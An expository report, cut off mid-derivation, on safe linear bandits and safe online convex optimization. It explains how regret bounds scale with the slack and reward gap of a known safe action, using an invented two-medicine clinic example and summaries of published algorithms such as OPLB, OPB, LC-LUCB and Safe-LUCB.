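# How regret in safe online learning depends on the slack of the known safe action

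## The setting: unknown constraints that must hold in every round

Safe online learning is an area of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions under a limit that is only partly known at the start. In each of T rounds, a learner, typically an algorithm, picks an action and observes a noisy outcome. It tries to earn as much reward as possible without ever picking an action that breaks the limit. Because the learner can find out which actions are safe only by acting, most algorithms with proven guarantees start from a single action certified as safe in advance and work outwards from it. How much reward they give up along the way depends on how far below the limit the starting action lies, and the guarantees weaken quickly as that distance shrinks.

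*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) was written with power grids in mind. An operator who steers electricity demand to save money must keep the grid within its operating limits from the first day. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) mentions a drug that relieves a symptom but must not cause too many side effects.

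In a version of the drug case with made-up numbers, a clinic treats patients one at a time with two medicines, A and B. Every regimen contains at least one unit of medicine in total. Each regimen has an average relief score and an average side-effect score, which may not exceed 0.5. The clinic knows from years of records that its standard regimen, two units of A, scores 0.4 on side effects and 0.3 on relief. The best regimen within the limit is one unit of B, which would score exactly 0.5 on side effects and 0.7 on relief, but the clinic does not know this.

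### Actions, rewards and costs

In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of d numbers, and its expected reward is θᵀx, the sum of its entries weighted by an unknown vector θ. The safe linear bandit also gives each action an expected cost φᵀx, where φ is another unknown vector, and the learner must keep this expected cost at or below a known threshold τ. After playing action xₜ in round t, the learner observes θᵀxₜ and φᵀxₜ, each with random noise.

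For the clinic, d = 2 and an action is a pair of doses. The standard regimen is (2, 0) and the limit is τ = 0.5. The clinic does not know φ = (0.2, 0.5), the side effects per unit of A and of B, or θ = (0.15, 0.7), the relief per unit.

The constraint applies to the expected cost. It rules out giving any patient a regimen whose average side effects are over the limit. A patient on a safe regimen may still react badly by chance, and that does not count as a breach.

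The theory also makes the standard assumptions that the learner knows a bound L on the length of the actions and a bound S on the length of θ and φ, and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with scale R. Other parts of the model differ somewhat between papers. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires that the reward itself not fall below a set level in any round. In the model of Amani and colleagues, the cost depends on the same unknown vector as the loss, through a known matrix, and the learner never observes the cost directly.

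### Regret and violation

Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing θ and φ. Write x* for the best safe action, the one with the highest expected reward among all actions with φᵀx ≤ τ. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ (θᵀx* − θᵀxₜ).

A clinic that always uses its standard regimen loses 0.4 of relief per patient, so its regret is 0.4T. A useful algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

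Violation measures how badly the learner breaks the constraint:

Σₜ max(φᵀxₜ − τ, 0).

Taking the maximum with zero prevents safe rounds from offsetting violations. Much of the older work on constrained bandits instead controls the plain sum of φᵀxₜ − τ. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) points out that a learner can then make up for a violation in one round by staying below the limit in another. Suppose the clinic alternates between regimens with side effects of 0.3 and 0.7. The plain sum is zero and the average patient is exactly at the limit, but every second patient is 0.2 over it, so the violation is 0.1T. The plain sum is the right measure for a budget of money, but not for patients.

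*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) also sets negative terms in the regret to zero, because an unsafe action can earn more than x* and would otherwise offset poor rounds. If every action is safe, the two definitions of regret agree, because no safe action earns more than x*.

The two main types of safety requirement are hard and soft constraints. A *hard constraint* requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ chosen in advance, no round violates the limit. A *soft constraint* only requires total violation to grow more slowly than T. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) use an intermediate requirement for each round in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. Their learner picks a probability distribution over actions each round, and only the average cost under that distribution has to stay below τ. A coin flip between regimens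 with side effects of 0.2 and 0.8 would pass, although half the patients would be well over the limit. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) traces the move from this averaged requirement to one on each action. The 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues adopts the per-action requirement, which Amani's group had imposed from the beginning.

### Estimating costs from past rounds

To stay safe the learner needs an estimate of φ and an honest statement of how wrong it might be. By round t it has played x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and observed costs c₁, …, cₜ₋₁. It collects the actions in a data matrix,

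Vₜ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that keeps Vₜ invertible. The matrix has large entries in directions the learner has played a lot. The regularized least-squares estimate of the cost vector is then φ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ, and the same formula with rewards in place of costs estimates θ.

Textbook error bars for regression assume that somebody fixed the actions beforehand. A bandit learner chooses each action in the light of earlier noise, which breaks that assumption. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that copes with the dependence, and the confidence set from their *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011) has become the standard tool. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once, the true φ lies in the ellipsoid of vectors φ′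 with

(φ′ − φ̂ₜ)ᵀ Vₜ (φ′ − φ̂ₜ) ≤ βₜ².

In the version that most safe-bandit papers use, the radius is

βₜ = R √(d log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S.

It grows with the square root of the dimension and only very slowly with time.

For any single action x, the ellipsoid translates into an error bar on its cost. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|φ̂ₜᵀx − φᵀx| ≤ βₜ‖x‖, with ‖x‖ = √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x).

The norm ‖x‖ is the length of x measured by the inverse data matrix, and the product βₜ‖x‖ is the *confidence width* of the action. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* that this measure is natural because the error bar is tighter for actions in directions the learner has played more often.

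After the clinic has treated 25 patients on the standard regimen, with λ = 1, the data matrix has 1 + 25·2² = 101 in the slot for medicine A and still has 1 in the slot for B. The width for one unit of A has fallen to about βₜ/10, but the width for one unit of B is still βₜ, as if the clinic had treated nobody.

Regret proofs in this area lean on one more fact, the elliptical potential lemma. Whatever sequence of actions the learner plays, the norms of those actions satisfy

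Σₜ ‖xₜ‖ ≤ √(2dT log(1 + TL²/λ)),

provided that λ is large enough relative to L². Multiplying by the radius, which contributes another √d, shows that the confidence widths summed over T rounds grow like d√T up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension the reason is easy to see: after t plays the width is roughly 1/√t, and these terms add up to about 2√T. The lemma covers only actions that the learner actually plays. An action in a direction that it keeps avoiding can be as uncertain in the last round as in the first.

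### The pessimistic safe set

Safe-bandit algorithms turn the error bars into a rule for what the learner may play. In round t the *pessimistic safe set* contains the actions that satisfy

φ̂ₜᵀx + βₜ‖x‖ ≤ τ,

so the estimated cost plus the full width must fit under the threshold. A regimen with estimated side effects of 0.42 and a width of 0.10 fails the test, since it might be as bad as 0.52. Once further data have cut the width to 0.06, and if the estimate has not moved, the clinic may use it.

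Equivalently, the pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe under every cost vector in the ellipsoid. The worst vector for a given action has an explicit formula, so there is no need to check infinitely many vectors, and Pacchiano and colleagues verify that it produces exactly the width above. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021) use the same construction in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* and call it the "conservative safe set". As long as the true φ lies in the ellipsoid, every action in the set is safe. Since φ lies in the ellipsoid in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that plays only from the pessimistic set meets the hard constraint.

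However, the set leaves out some safe actions, often including the best one. One unit of B has a true cost of exactly 0.5. The upper end of its error bar is at least the true cost, so this regimen almost never passes the test, however much data the clinic gathers. The learner can get ever closer to the best regimen but has to stay slightly short of it. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". Ordinary linear bandits don't have this loss because the best action is always available.

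Replacing the plus sign in the test with a minus sign gives an optimistic set, which contains every action that might still be safe. Hutchinson and colleagues use both sets, since the true safe set lies between them.

### Why the first action needs a certificate

In round one there are no data, so the pessimistic set must rest on prior knowledge alone. Sometimes a bound on the size of φ is enough. If φ has length at most S, then any action of length at most τ/S is safe, and Amani and colleagues start exploring inside a region they derive in a similar way. This works for them because their action set surrounds the origin, where a linear constraint function is zero.

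The clinic does not have this advantage, because it cannot leave a patient untreated. Suppose it knows only that φ has length at most 1. The shortest vector available is half a unit of each medicine, and even that could have side effects of about 0.71, while every other regimen could have worse. So whichever regimen the clinic tries first, some cost vector consistent with what it knows puts that regimen over the limit. If that vector is the true one, the clinic breaks the constraint with its first patient, and no estimation method could have prevented it.

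This is why work on hard constraints also assumes a *known safe action* x₀, which the learner is told before round one will satisfy the constraint. Pacchiano and colleagues call such an action "absolutely necessary" for their problem, and Gangrade and Saligrama also say that hard enforcement is impossible without one. The assumption is often mild in practice. Chaudhary and Kalathil point out that a real system usually already runs a conservative baseline and has plenty of data on its performance.

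Many papers assume that the learner also knows the expected cost of the safe action, c₀. When Pacchiano and colleagues construct the pessimistic set, they treat the cost in the direction of x₀ as exact and estimate only the rest, so x₀ belongs to the set in every round. A learner that doesn't know c₀ can begin by repeating x₀ until it has estimated the distance from c₀ to the threshold within a factor of two. In Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm, this takes a number of rounds proportional to one over the square of the distance, so the initial phase is longer when x₀ is closer to the limit.

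Knowing one safe action is not enough if playing it reveals nothing about the others. If the actions are K unrelated treatments, each with its own cost, repeating the safe treatment never shows whether another is safe, and the only way to find out is to try it on someone without knowing that it is safe. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that the hard-constrained problem has no solution in this case. Their positive results require linear costs and an action set that is star-convex around x₀, meaning that it contains the line segment from x₀ to each of its actions.

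### Slack, reward gap and a confusing name

Two numbers describe the quality of a known safe action. Its *slack* is s = τ − c₀, the distance between its expected cost and the threshold. With several constraints, the slack is the smallest of these distances. Its *reward gap* is Δ₀ = θᵀx* − θᵀx₀, the expected reward that the learner gives up each time it plays x₀ instead of the best safe action. The clinic's standard regimen has a slack of 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.4, so its *gap-to-slack ratio* Δ₀/s is 4. Hard safety inflates the usual regret bounds by a factor equal to this ratio.

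Pacchiano and colleagues use 1 − r₀ in place of Δ₀, where r₀ is the expected reward of the safe action and 1 is the largest reward their model allows. For the clinic, that would be 0.7 rather than 0.4. Because 1 − r₀ is never smaller than Δ₀, bounds in this form can look somewhat worse than they need to. In papers that place the safe action at the origin with zero cost, the slack s equals τ and does not appear separately, so a regret bound with τ in the denominator is a bound in terms of slack.

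Other actions have slack too, whether or not the learner knows it. One unit of A has side effects of 0.2, so its slack is 0.3, three times that of the standard regimen. The largest slack of any available action is called the *Slater constant*, after Slater's condition in optimization theory, which requires it to be positive.

The term "safety gap" has two incompatible meanings in this literature. Pacchiano and colleagues, and Chaudhary and Kalathil, use it for τ − c₀, the slack of the starting action. Amani and colleagues use it for the slack of the *optimal* action x*. The clinic's safety gap is therefore 0.1 by the first definition and zero by the second.

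With a linear reward and a convex action set, a positive gap at the optimum means that the constraint does not affect which action is best. If some action beyond the limit were better than x*, the learner could move a little way from x* towards it, gain reward and still be safe, so x* would not have been optimal. The gap in Amani's sense is therefore zero whenever the constraint does affect which action is best, and their algorithm then learns more slowly. Zero slack at the starting action is far more serious, because the guarantees then fail altogether. In this report, "slack" on its own always refers to the known safe action.

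### When an adversary chooses the losses

In a safe linear bandit the reward vector θ stays fixed while the learner estimates it. Online convex optimization drops that assumption. In each round the learner picks an action xₜ while an adversary picks a convex loss function fₜ, possibly in response to the learner's earlier actions. The learner suffers fₜ(xₜ) and then gets to see the function, or at least its gradient at xₜ. Regret compares the total loss with that of the best single safe action in hindsight:

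Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − min Σₜ fₜ(x), where the minimum runs over all safe x.

*Safe* online convex optimization adds the same kind of unknown linear constraint as before, fixed over time and observed with noise. In the clinical example, each patient might care about a different mix of symptoms, and the patients might arrive in the worst possible order, but the side effects of the two medicines follow the same rule throughout. Earlier work on online convex optimization with constraints generally allowed violations and tried to keep their total small. Chaudhary and Kalathil presented their algorithm as the first to have a regret guarantee while satisfying unknown linear constraints in every round with high probability.

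The confidence widths, the pessimistic safe set and the need for a known safe action all carry over, since they concern only the constraint. The learner no longer has to explore to learn about rewards, because it sees each loss function after acting. But it cannot predict the next loss function from past ones, and the set of actions it can certify as safe keeps changing, while its optimization method is designed for a fixed set. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the bandit version does not have this second problem.

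## How slack pays for exploration

A learner under a hard constraint often cannot yet certify that a promising action is safe. It usually moves the action toward the known safe action x₀ until the result is certain to satisfy the constraint, then tries that instead. The slack of x₀ determines how far the learner has to move the action, and so how much reward it gives up and how much it learns.

### Mixing in the safe action

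Suppose the learner would like to play an action y, and its data imply only that the cost of y is at most τ + w. The possible overrun w is the confidence width of y, up to a constant factor that depends on how the algorithm chose y. Instead of y, the learner plays the mixture

a = ρy + (1 − ρ)x₀,

where the weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. Because costs are linear, the cost of the mixture is the weighted average of the two costs. The safe action costs τ − s, so the mixture costs at most

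ρ(τ + w) + (1 − ρ)(τ − s) = τ + ρw − (1 − ρ)s.

This stays at or below τ as long as ρw, the overrun that y might contribute, is no larger than (1 − ρ)s, the slack that x₀ contributes. Solving for ρ gives

ρ ≤ s/(s + w).

In the clinic, the standard regimen is two units of medicine A, with a slack of 0.1. Suppose the clinic can tell from its data that one unit of B has a side-effect score of at most 0.6, which is 0.1 over the limit. Then ρ can be as high as 1/2, and the clinic may prescribe one unit of A with half a unit of B. The side-effect score of this mix is at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the limit.

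The same rule applies to the first trial of B. At that point the clinic knows that A adds 0.2 per unit and that φ has length at most 1, so one unit of B could score as high as 0.98. The largest safe weight is about 0.17, so the first patient to receive any B gets about 1.66 units of A and 0.17 units of B.

The learner can choose ρ without knowing s. In Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm, it searches for the largest ρ at which the mixture passes the pessimistic test, which is an easy one-variable problem. The formula guarantees that this ρ is not too small. Gangrade and Saligrama credit the idea to Hutchinson and colleagues. With several constraints, the same weight must satisfy all of them, and using the smallest slack and the largest overrun in the formula gives a weight that does.

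### The cost of one diluted round

Rewards are linear too, so the mixture falls short of the best safe action x* by the weighted average of the two shortfalls. Take the favourable case in which y is as good as x*. The whole loss then comes from the share of x₀ in the mixture:

(1 − ρ)Δ₀ = Δ₀·w/(s + w) ≤ Δ₀·w/s.

With w = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.5, a slack of 0.2 allows ρ = 0.8, and the round loses 0.10 of reward. With a slack of 0.02, ρ falls to about 0.29 and the loss rises to about 0.36.

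The simpler expression Δ₀w/s gives 0.125 in the first case, which is close. In the second it gives 1.25, which is far too high, because playing only x₀ would lose just 0.5. The approximation becomes accurate once w is small compared with s. At w = 0.001 the two losses are about 0.0025 and 0.024, so a tenfold cut in slack makes the loss per round almost ten times as large.

### What a diluted action reveals

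The clinic can learn about B only by using a regimen that includes some of it. It knows what A contributes to the side effects and can subtract that from what it observes. The remainder is ρ times the effect of a full unit of B, plus all of the noise. Dividing by ρ gives an estimate for the full unit, but also makes the noise 1/ρ times as large. The clinic therefore needs about 1/ρ² patients on the diluted regimen to learn as much as it would from one patient on a full unit of B. That is about 1.6 patients for ρ = 0.8 and about 12 for ρ ≈ 0.29.

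The same thing happens in higher dimensions. In the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, the learner needs to estimate costs only in directions perpendicular to x₀. Mixing multiplies the perpendicular part of an action by ρ but leaves its direction unchanged, so the learner still explores the intended direction, but with a weaker signal.

When the slack is small, this creates a feedback loop. The small slack forces ρ to be small, a small ρ makes w fall slowly, and ρ has to stay small while w is large. For a rough estimate of how long this can last, suppose that only one direction is unknown, that the learner's estimate is already correct, and that the width of y starts at 1 and falls as 1/√n, where n is the equivalent number of full-strength observations. A learner that could play y itself would reduce the width to 0.1 in about 100 rounds and to 0.02 in about 2,500.

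A learner that plays the largest safe mixture in each round takes much longer. It needs about 900 rounds for the width to fall to the size of the slack when the slack is 0.1, and about 32,000 when the slack is 0.02. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of rounds grows like 1/s². Throughout this period ρ is below one half, so the learner loses more than half of Δ₀ in every round.

### Adding up the rounds

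The elliptical potential lemma cannot be used to get the total regret by summing Δ₀w/s over all rounds, because it covers only the widths of actions the learner plays. Here w is the width of y, which the learner has only proposed. As the calculation above shows, w may shrink slowly.

The argument still works because a heavily diluted action has a small width of its own. If ρ = s/(s + w), then 1 − ρ = ρw/s, so the loss in the round is exactly

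(1 − ρ)Δ₀ = (Δ₀/s)·ρw.

When the learner knows the cost of x₀, ρw is the width of the mixture it plays. These widths add up to about d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the total loss from dilution is of order (Δ₀/s)·d√T.

In the numerical example, the mixture has a width of 0.04 when the slack is 0.2 and about 0.014 when the slack is 0.02. Multiplying these widths by the gap-to-slack ratios, 2.5 and 25, again gives losses of 0.10 and 0.36. With the smaller slack, the learner tests less uncertainty per round and loses ten times as much per unit of uncertainty tested.

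So far y has been as good as x*. In general it has a shortfall of its own. An algorithm that chooses y optimistically keeps this shortfall within a constant multiple of the reward width of y, and dilution scales it down by ρ as well. These shortfalls therefore add another term of order d√T, without any factor for the slack. The two parts together give regret of order

(1 + Δ₀/s)·d√T,

compared with d√T for a linear bandit without a safety constraint. Gangrade and Saligrama describe the extra factor as the "price" of always being safe.

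A learner that always plays x₀ has regret Δ₀T, and this guarantee does not improve on that until T exceeds roughly d²/s². For the clinic, with d = 2 and a slack of 0.1, this threshold is about 400 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a slack of 0.02, it would be about 10,000.

If the learner does not know c₀ exactly, the slack also has to cover the uncertainty about x₀. Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm returns to x₀ whenever the width of x₀ exceeds a third of the estimated slack. Once the width is below that threshold, ρw is at most about twice the width of the mixture, and the same summation applies. The extra rounds at x₀ add a loss that scales with Δ₀/s² and grows only logarithmically with T.

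### Mixing in the proof, and mixing at a fixed weight

Some algorithms, such as the 2024 algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, don't compute a mixture. The learner plays the action in the pessimistic safe set with the highest optimistic reward, meaning the estimated reward plus an error bar. The usual regret proof requires the optimistic reward of the chosen action to be at least as high as the true reward of x*. This holds without a safety constraint because x* is one of the options, but x* is often missing from the pessimistic set.

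Their proof uses a mixture of x* and x₀ in place of x*. The mixture does belong to the set, but its true reward is (1 − ρ)Δ₀ lower than that of x*. The algorithm makes up the difference by widening all its reward error bars. A factor of 1 + 2Δ₀/s is enough in every round because w cancels out of the calculation. The regret is then at most the sum of the widened error bars, which gives the bound above with a slightly different constant.

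The learner must set the stretching factor before it has learned how good x* is, so the bound contains 1 − r₀ instead of Δ₀. The clinic would stretch its error bars by a factor of 15, although 9 would be enough.

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm mixes a safe action with a random one whenever the learner needs to explore, and the weight on the random action never changes. Their constraint is a minimum reward, so the slack is the baseline's guaranteed reward minus that minimum. They call this slack an "exploration budget". Because the weight does not depend on the data, it has to allow for the largest drop in reward that any exploratory action could cause. It can therefore be at most the slack divided by a bound on that drop.

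In their simulation, the baseline earns 2.24, the floor is 80% of that, and the bound on the drop is 2, so ρ = 0.448/2 = 0.224. At that weight, it takes about 20 exploratory rounds to learn what one undiluted round would reveal. The weight stays at 0.224 even if the learner certifies a better action and replaces the baseline with it, whereas the adaptive weight s/(s + w) rises toward 1 as w shrinks.

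The difference matters when the slack is small. Khezeli and Bitar's learner keeps exploring until it has gathered information proportional to √T in every direction. At a fixed weight, that could take on the order of √T/s² rounds, whereas the adaptive bound contains only one factor of 1/s.

### Why the ratio matters, and not the slack alone

A small slack does little harm if there is also little to gain by moving away from x₀. For example, suppose a clinic gives a medicine at a dose x between 0 and 1, and the relief is rx for some constant r. The side effects equal x, though the clinic doesn't know this, and they must not exceed s. The clinic does know that a dose of zero is safe, and this dose has slack s. The best safe dose is s, so the reward gap is Δ₀ = rs and the gap-to-slack ratio is r, whatever the limit is.

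If the limit falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the starting dose is ten times closer to the boundary, but the best safe dose is also ten times smaller, so the formula (1 + Δ₀/s)·d√T does not change. Over a fixed number of patients the regret can fall, because a clinic that never treated anyone would lose only 0.02r per patient instead of 0.2r.

*Safety by Design* (2026) studies a related model with continuous actions. The zero action has zero cost and the threshold is positive, so the learner can start safely without a certificate. The threshold applies to the realized cost, including noise. Since the noise grows with the action, scaling an action down reduces both its average cost and the fluctuations around that average.

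When x* lies on the constraint boundary, the slack of x₀ equals the extra cost of x*, so Δ₀/s is the reward gained per unit of extra cost in moving from x₀ to x*. In the dose example, there is only one direction to move and the rate is always r.

The clinic with two medicines has more freedom because it can replace A with B. If the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.42, the slack of the standard regimen falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The best safe regimen is then about 0.27 units of A with 0.73 units of B, which gives a relief score of about 0.55. The reward gap falls only from 0.4 to 0.25, so the ratio of gap to slack rises from 4 to nearly 13. At a limit of 0.4 the slack would be zero, but a third of a unit of A with two thirds of a unit of B would still be safe and give 0.22 more relief than the standard regimen. The ratio therefore grows without bound as the limit approaches 0.4. The regret guarantee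 deteriorates in this situation because a much better action exists that uses hardly more of the limit than x₀.

### When the learner can mix

Mixing two actions works if the cost function is linear or convex, because the cost of the mixture is then at most the weighted average of the two actions' costs. If two drugs interact badly, a combination may be worse than either drug alone, and using the formula for ρ no longer guarantees the patient's safety.

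The mixture must also be an action the learner can take. This is always true if the action set is convex, but since the learner only moves toward x₀, it is enough for the set to be star-convex around x₀. Gangrade and Saligrama give the example of K treatments with adjustable doses, where each patient receives at most one treatment. The action set consists of K line segments that meet at a dose of zero, so it is not convex. The learner can still start any treatment at a low dose, raise it as the data allow, and eventually find the most effective safe dose across all K treatments.

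On a set like this, mixing means stopping earlier along a segment. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) therefore divides the uncertainty in safe linear bandits into two parts, the reward and how far the safe set extends in each direction. The shape also keeps the computation manageable, because Pacchiano and colleagues show that the highest optimistic reward on each segment is either at x₀ or at the farthest point the learner can certify as safe, which leaves the learner only a few candidates to compare.

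With finitely many separate actions, the learner cannot choose an action between x₀ and y. For example, a surgeon choosing among K operations cannot perform part of a new one. If the constraint applies to every action, a large slack on the established operation does not make the first use of another operation any safer.

The learner can still use the slack if the constraint applies only to the average cost of a randomized policy, as in the 2020 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues. It plays y with probability ρ and x₀ otherwise. The average cost is weighted as before, so the same limit on ρ applies. Randomizing is more informative than diluting because the learner observes y itself whenever it plays it, so it needs about 1/ρ rounds for each full observation instead of 1/ρ². But it also takes the full risk of y in those rounds. With w = 0.05 and a slack of 0.2, about four rounds in five would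 use an action that might be 0.05 over the limit.

Randomizing can also change which policy is best. Pacchiano and colleagues simulate four actions with average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If each action had to meet the cost threshold of 0.1 on its own, only the first would be safe, and the best average reward would be 0.1. A fair coin flip between the first and fourth earns 0.4 on average at an average cost of exactly 0.1, but the fourth action's average cost is 0.1 over the threshold whenever the coin selects it. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that with one constraint, some best policy uses at most two actions. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* points out that when the best policy is a mixture, a learner can have low regret measured on its mixtures while the regret of the individual actions it plays grows in proportion to T.

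## Regret bounds for safe bandits

Published algorithms for safe bandits use different methods to achieve the factor 1 + Δ₀/s, or close to it. The method determines what the learner must know in advance and how much computation each round takes.

### Stretching the reward error bars

Pacchiano and colleagues introduced OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit) in 2020 for the averaged constraint, where the learner picks a policy, or probability distribution over actions, in each round. OPLB picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose average cost passes the pessimistic test.

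The error bars for costs have the usual length, but those for rewards are 1 + 2/s times as long, where s is the slack of the known safe action. With a slack of 0.1, they are 21 times as long. The learner therefore needs to know s or have a good estimate of it.

The longer bars guarantee optimism, meaning that the optimistic reward of the chosen policy is at least r*, the true reward of the best safe policy. Without optimism, the learner could settle on a mediocre policy for which it already has plenty of data and never gather the data needed to certify a better one.

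Ordinary error bars may not guarantee optimism while the best policy is still uncertified. Suppose the cost of the best policy has a confidence width of C. Its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2C, because the estimate may be too high by C and the test adds C again. A mixture that gives the best policy a weight of ρ = s/(s + 2C), and x₀ the rest, passes the test. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this model, so the mixture earns at least ρr*. One ordinary error bar covers any error in the reward estimate, and the extra length adds at least ρ·2C/s. The optimistic reward of the mixture is therefore at least

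ρ(r* + 2C/s) = (s·r* + 2C·1)/(s + 2C).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of r* and 1, so it cannot be smaller than r*. The policy the learner picks has an optimistic reward at least as high as this mixture. For example, if s = 0.1, C = 0.05 and r* = 0.7, then ρ = 0.5. The mixture is sure to earn 0.35 and the extra length adds 0.5, for a total of 0.85, which is above 0.7.

The calculation assumes that a policy's ordinary reward error bar is at least as long as its cost error bar. This is true here because both estimates use the same actions, and the learner already knows the cost of x₀, so it has one fewer dimension to estimate for cost than for reward.

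With optimism, the regret is at most the sum of the stretched error bars, which is of order (1 + 2/s)·d√T up to logarithmic factors. Pacchiano and colleagues write this as d√T/(τ − c₀). The learner draws its action at random, so the action it plays differs from its policy's average action. These differences mostly cancel over time and add a smaller term of order √(dT)/s.

For K separate arms, treating each arm as its own dimension gives a general regret bound of order K√T/s. A specialized version called OPB keeps a separate average for each arm, which reduces the bound to order √(KT)/s. With 100 arms, this is ten times smaller. After n plays of an arm, its error bar is proportional to 1/√n, so the error bars over those plays add up to an amount proportional to √n. Since there are T plays in total, the sum over all arms is largest when the learner plays each arm equally often, and is then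 proportional to √(KT).

OPB is also easy to run. In each round it solves a linear program that maximizes the average optimistic reward subject to a limit on the average pessimistic cost. Some optimal solution uses at most two arms, so the learner can find one by checking every arm and every pair of arms. OPLB has no similarly simple method, and Pacchiano and colleagues describe it as intractable for general action sets.

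### Giving the safe action credit for its reward

The factor 1 + 2/s is larger than necessary because the 2020 proof counts the reward from x₀'s share of the mixture as zero.

In the 2024 journal version, Pacchiano and colleagues keep the r₀ term, and the stretching factor becomes 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s. For the clinic, this lowers the factor from 21 to 15. The improvement is much larger if the safe action is good. With r₀ = 0.95 and the same slack of 0.1, the factor falls from 21 to 2.

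The regret bounds become

(1 + (1 − r₀)/s)·d√T for OPLB, and (1 + (1 − r₀)/s)·√(KT) for OPB.

LC-LUCB, the same paper's hard-constraint algorithm, whose proof the previous section outlined, uses the same stretching factor and also has the first of these two bounds. Replacing the averaged constraint with the hard one therefore does not change the order of the bound, though the best safe action may earn less reward than the best policy.

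A further extension makes it clearer what the slack multiplies. When rewards and costs are nonlinear functions, the algorithm leaves the reward error bars alone and gives each policy a bonus of (1 − r₀)/s times the uncertainty about its *cost*. Under the averaged constraint, the leading terms of the regret bound are

√(T·Dᵣ) + ((1 − r₀)/s)·√(T·D_c),

where Dᵣ and D_c measure how hard the reward function and the cost function are to learn. Only the second term depends on the slack. In the linear bandit, rewards and costs have the same dimension d, so the two terms look alike and the difference is easy to miss. If a treatment's side effects depended on two or three features and its benefits on fifty, a small slack would do much less damage than the linear formula suggests. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open how to run such an algorithm efficiently.

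### Lowering the threshold in simulation

Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on the four actions from the coin-flip example in the previous section. Each action returns a reward and a cost, both either 0 or 1. The first action is the known safe one, and its cost is always zero, so the slack equals the threshold τ. They lowered the threshold in steps and averaged 10 runs at each one. The journal version covers thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2.

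The fourth arm has the highest average reward, 0.7, and an average cost of 0.2, so it is safe at all four thresholds. The best policy therefore never changes, and the reward gap stays at 0.6 while the slack falls. At the three higher thresholds, every arm is safe, so any extra regret there comes from the learner's caution.

Pacchiano and colleagues plot the regret but do not tabulate it. The regret rose as the threshold fell, while the cost stayed within the limit and the reward approached that of the best policy.

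| Threshold τ (= slack) | Gap-to-slack ratio Δ₀/s | Stretching factor 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 |

The way OPB treats the fourth arm explains much of this. At a threshold of 0.8, the learner may give that arm all the probability as soon as its pessimistic cost falls below 0.8, which takes only a rough estimate. At 0.5, the estimate must be twice as precise, which takes about four times as many plays. At 0.2, the arm's true cost equals the threshold and its pessimistic cost almost never falls that low, so the learner has to keep some probability on the safe arm or another low-cost policy for the whole run. If the learner is uncertain by 0.05 about the fourth arm's cost and mixes that arm only with the safe arm, it can give the fourth arm a probability of 0.8 and loses 0.12 per round on average.

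The experiment gives stronger evidence that regret rises as the slack shrinks than it does for the theory's exact formula. A learner that uses the prescribed stretching factor explores more when the slack is small, whether or not the problem requires it, so the algorithm may cause some of the rise in regret. Pacchiano and colleagues also ran OPB on random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms at thresholds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and report that regret grows inversely with the slack. But changing the threshold in a random problem can also change the best policy, and three thresholds are too few to distinguish growth proportional to 1/s from growth proportional to Δ₀/s.

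The bounds are far too loose to predict regret in a problem of this size. With a failure probability of 1% and a threshold of 0.8, the journal version's bound for OPB takes about 124,000 rounds to fall below 0.6T, the regret from always playing the safe arm. At a threshold of 0.2, it takes about 1.3 million rounds.

### Exploring before optimizing

Amani and colleagues studied the hard constraint a year before OPLB and took a more cautious approach. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with a pure exploration phase, in which it plays random actions from a small region around the origin that is known to be safe. In later rounds, it chooses the action with the highest optimistic reward in the pessimistic safe set.

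The size of this region is proportional to the slack of the starting action, which is τ because the origin has zero cost. As with diluted actions, halving τ means the learner needs about four times as many exploratory rounds for the same precision.

How long the learner should explore depends on g, the slack of the *best* action. If g is positive, the best action passes the pessimistic test once the confidence width is below about g/2. This takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/g², up to logarithmic factors. From then on, the best action is always available, as in an ordinary linear bandit, and total regret grows like √T.

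If g is zero, the best action almost never passes the test. Suppose the learner explores for N rounds and loses a constant amount in each. Its error bars are then of order 1/√N, and with no guarantee that they shrink any further, it may fall short of the best action by about that much in every later round. The total is of order

N + T/√N,

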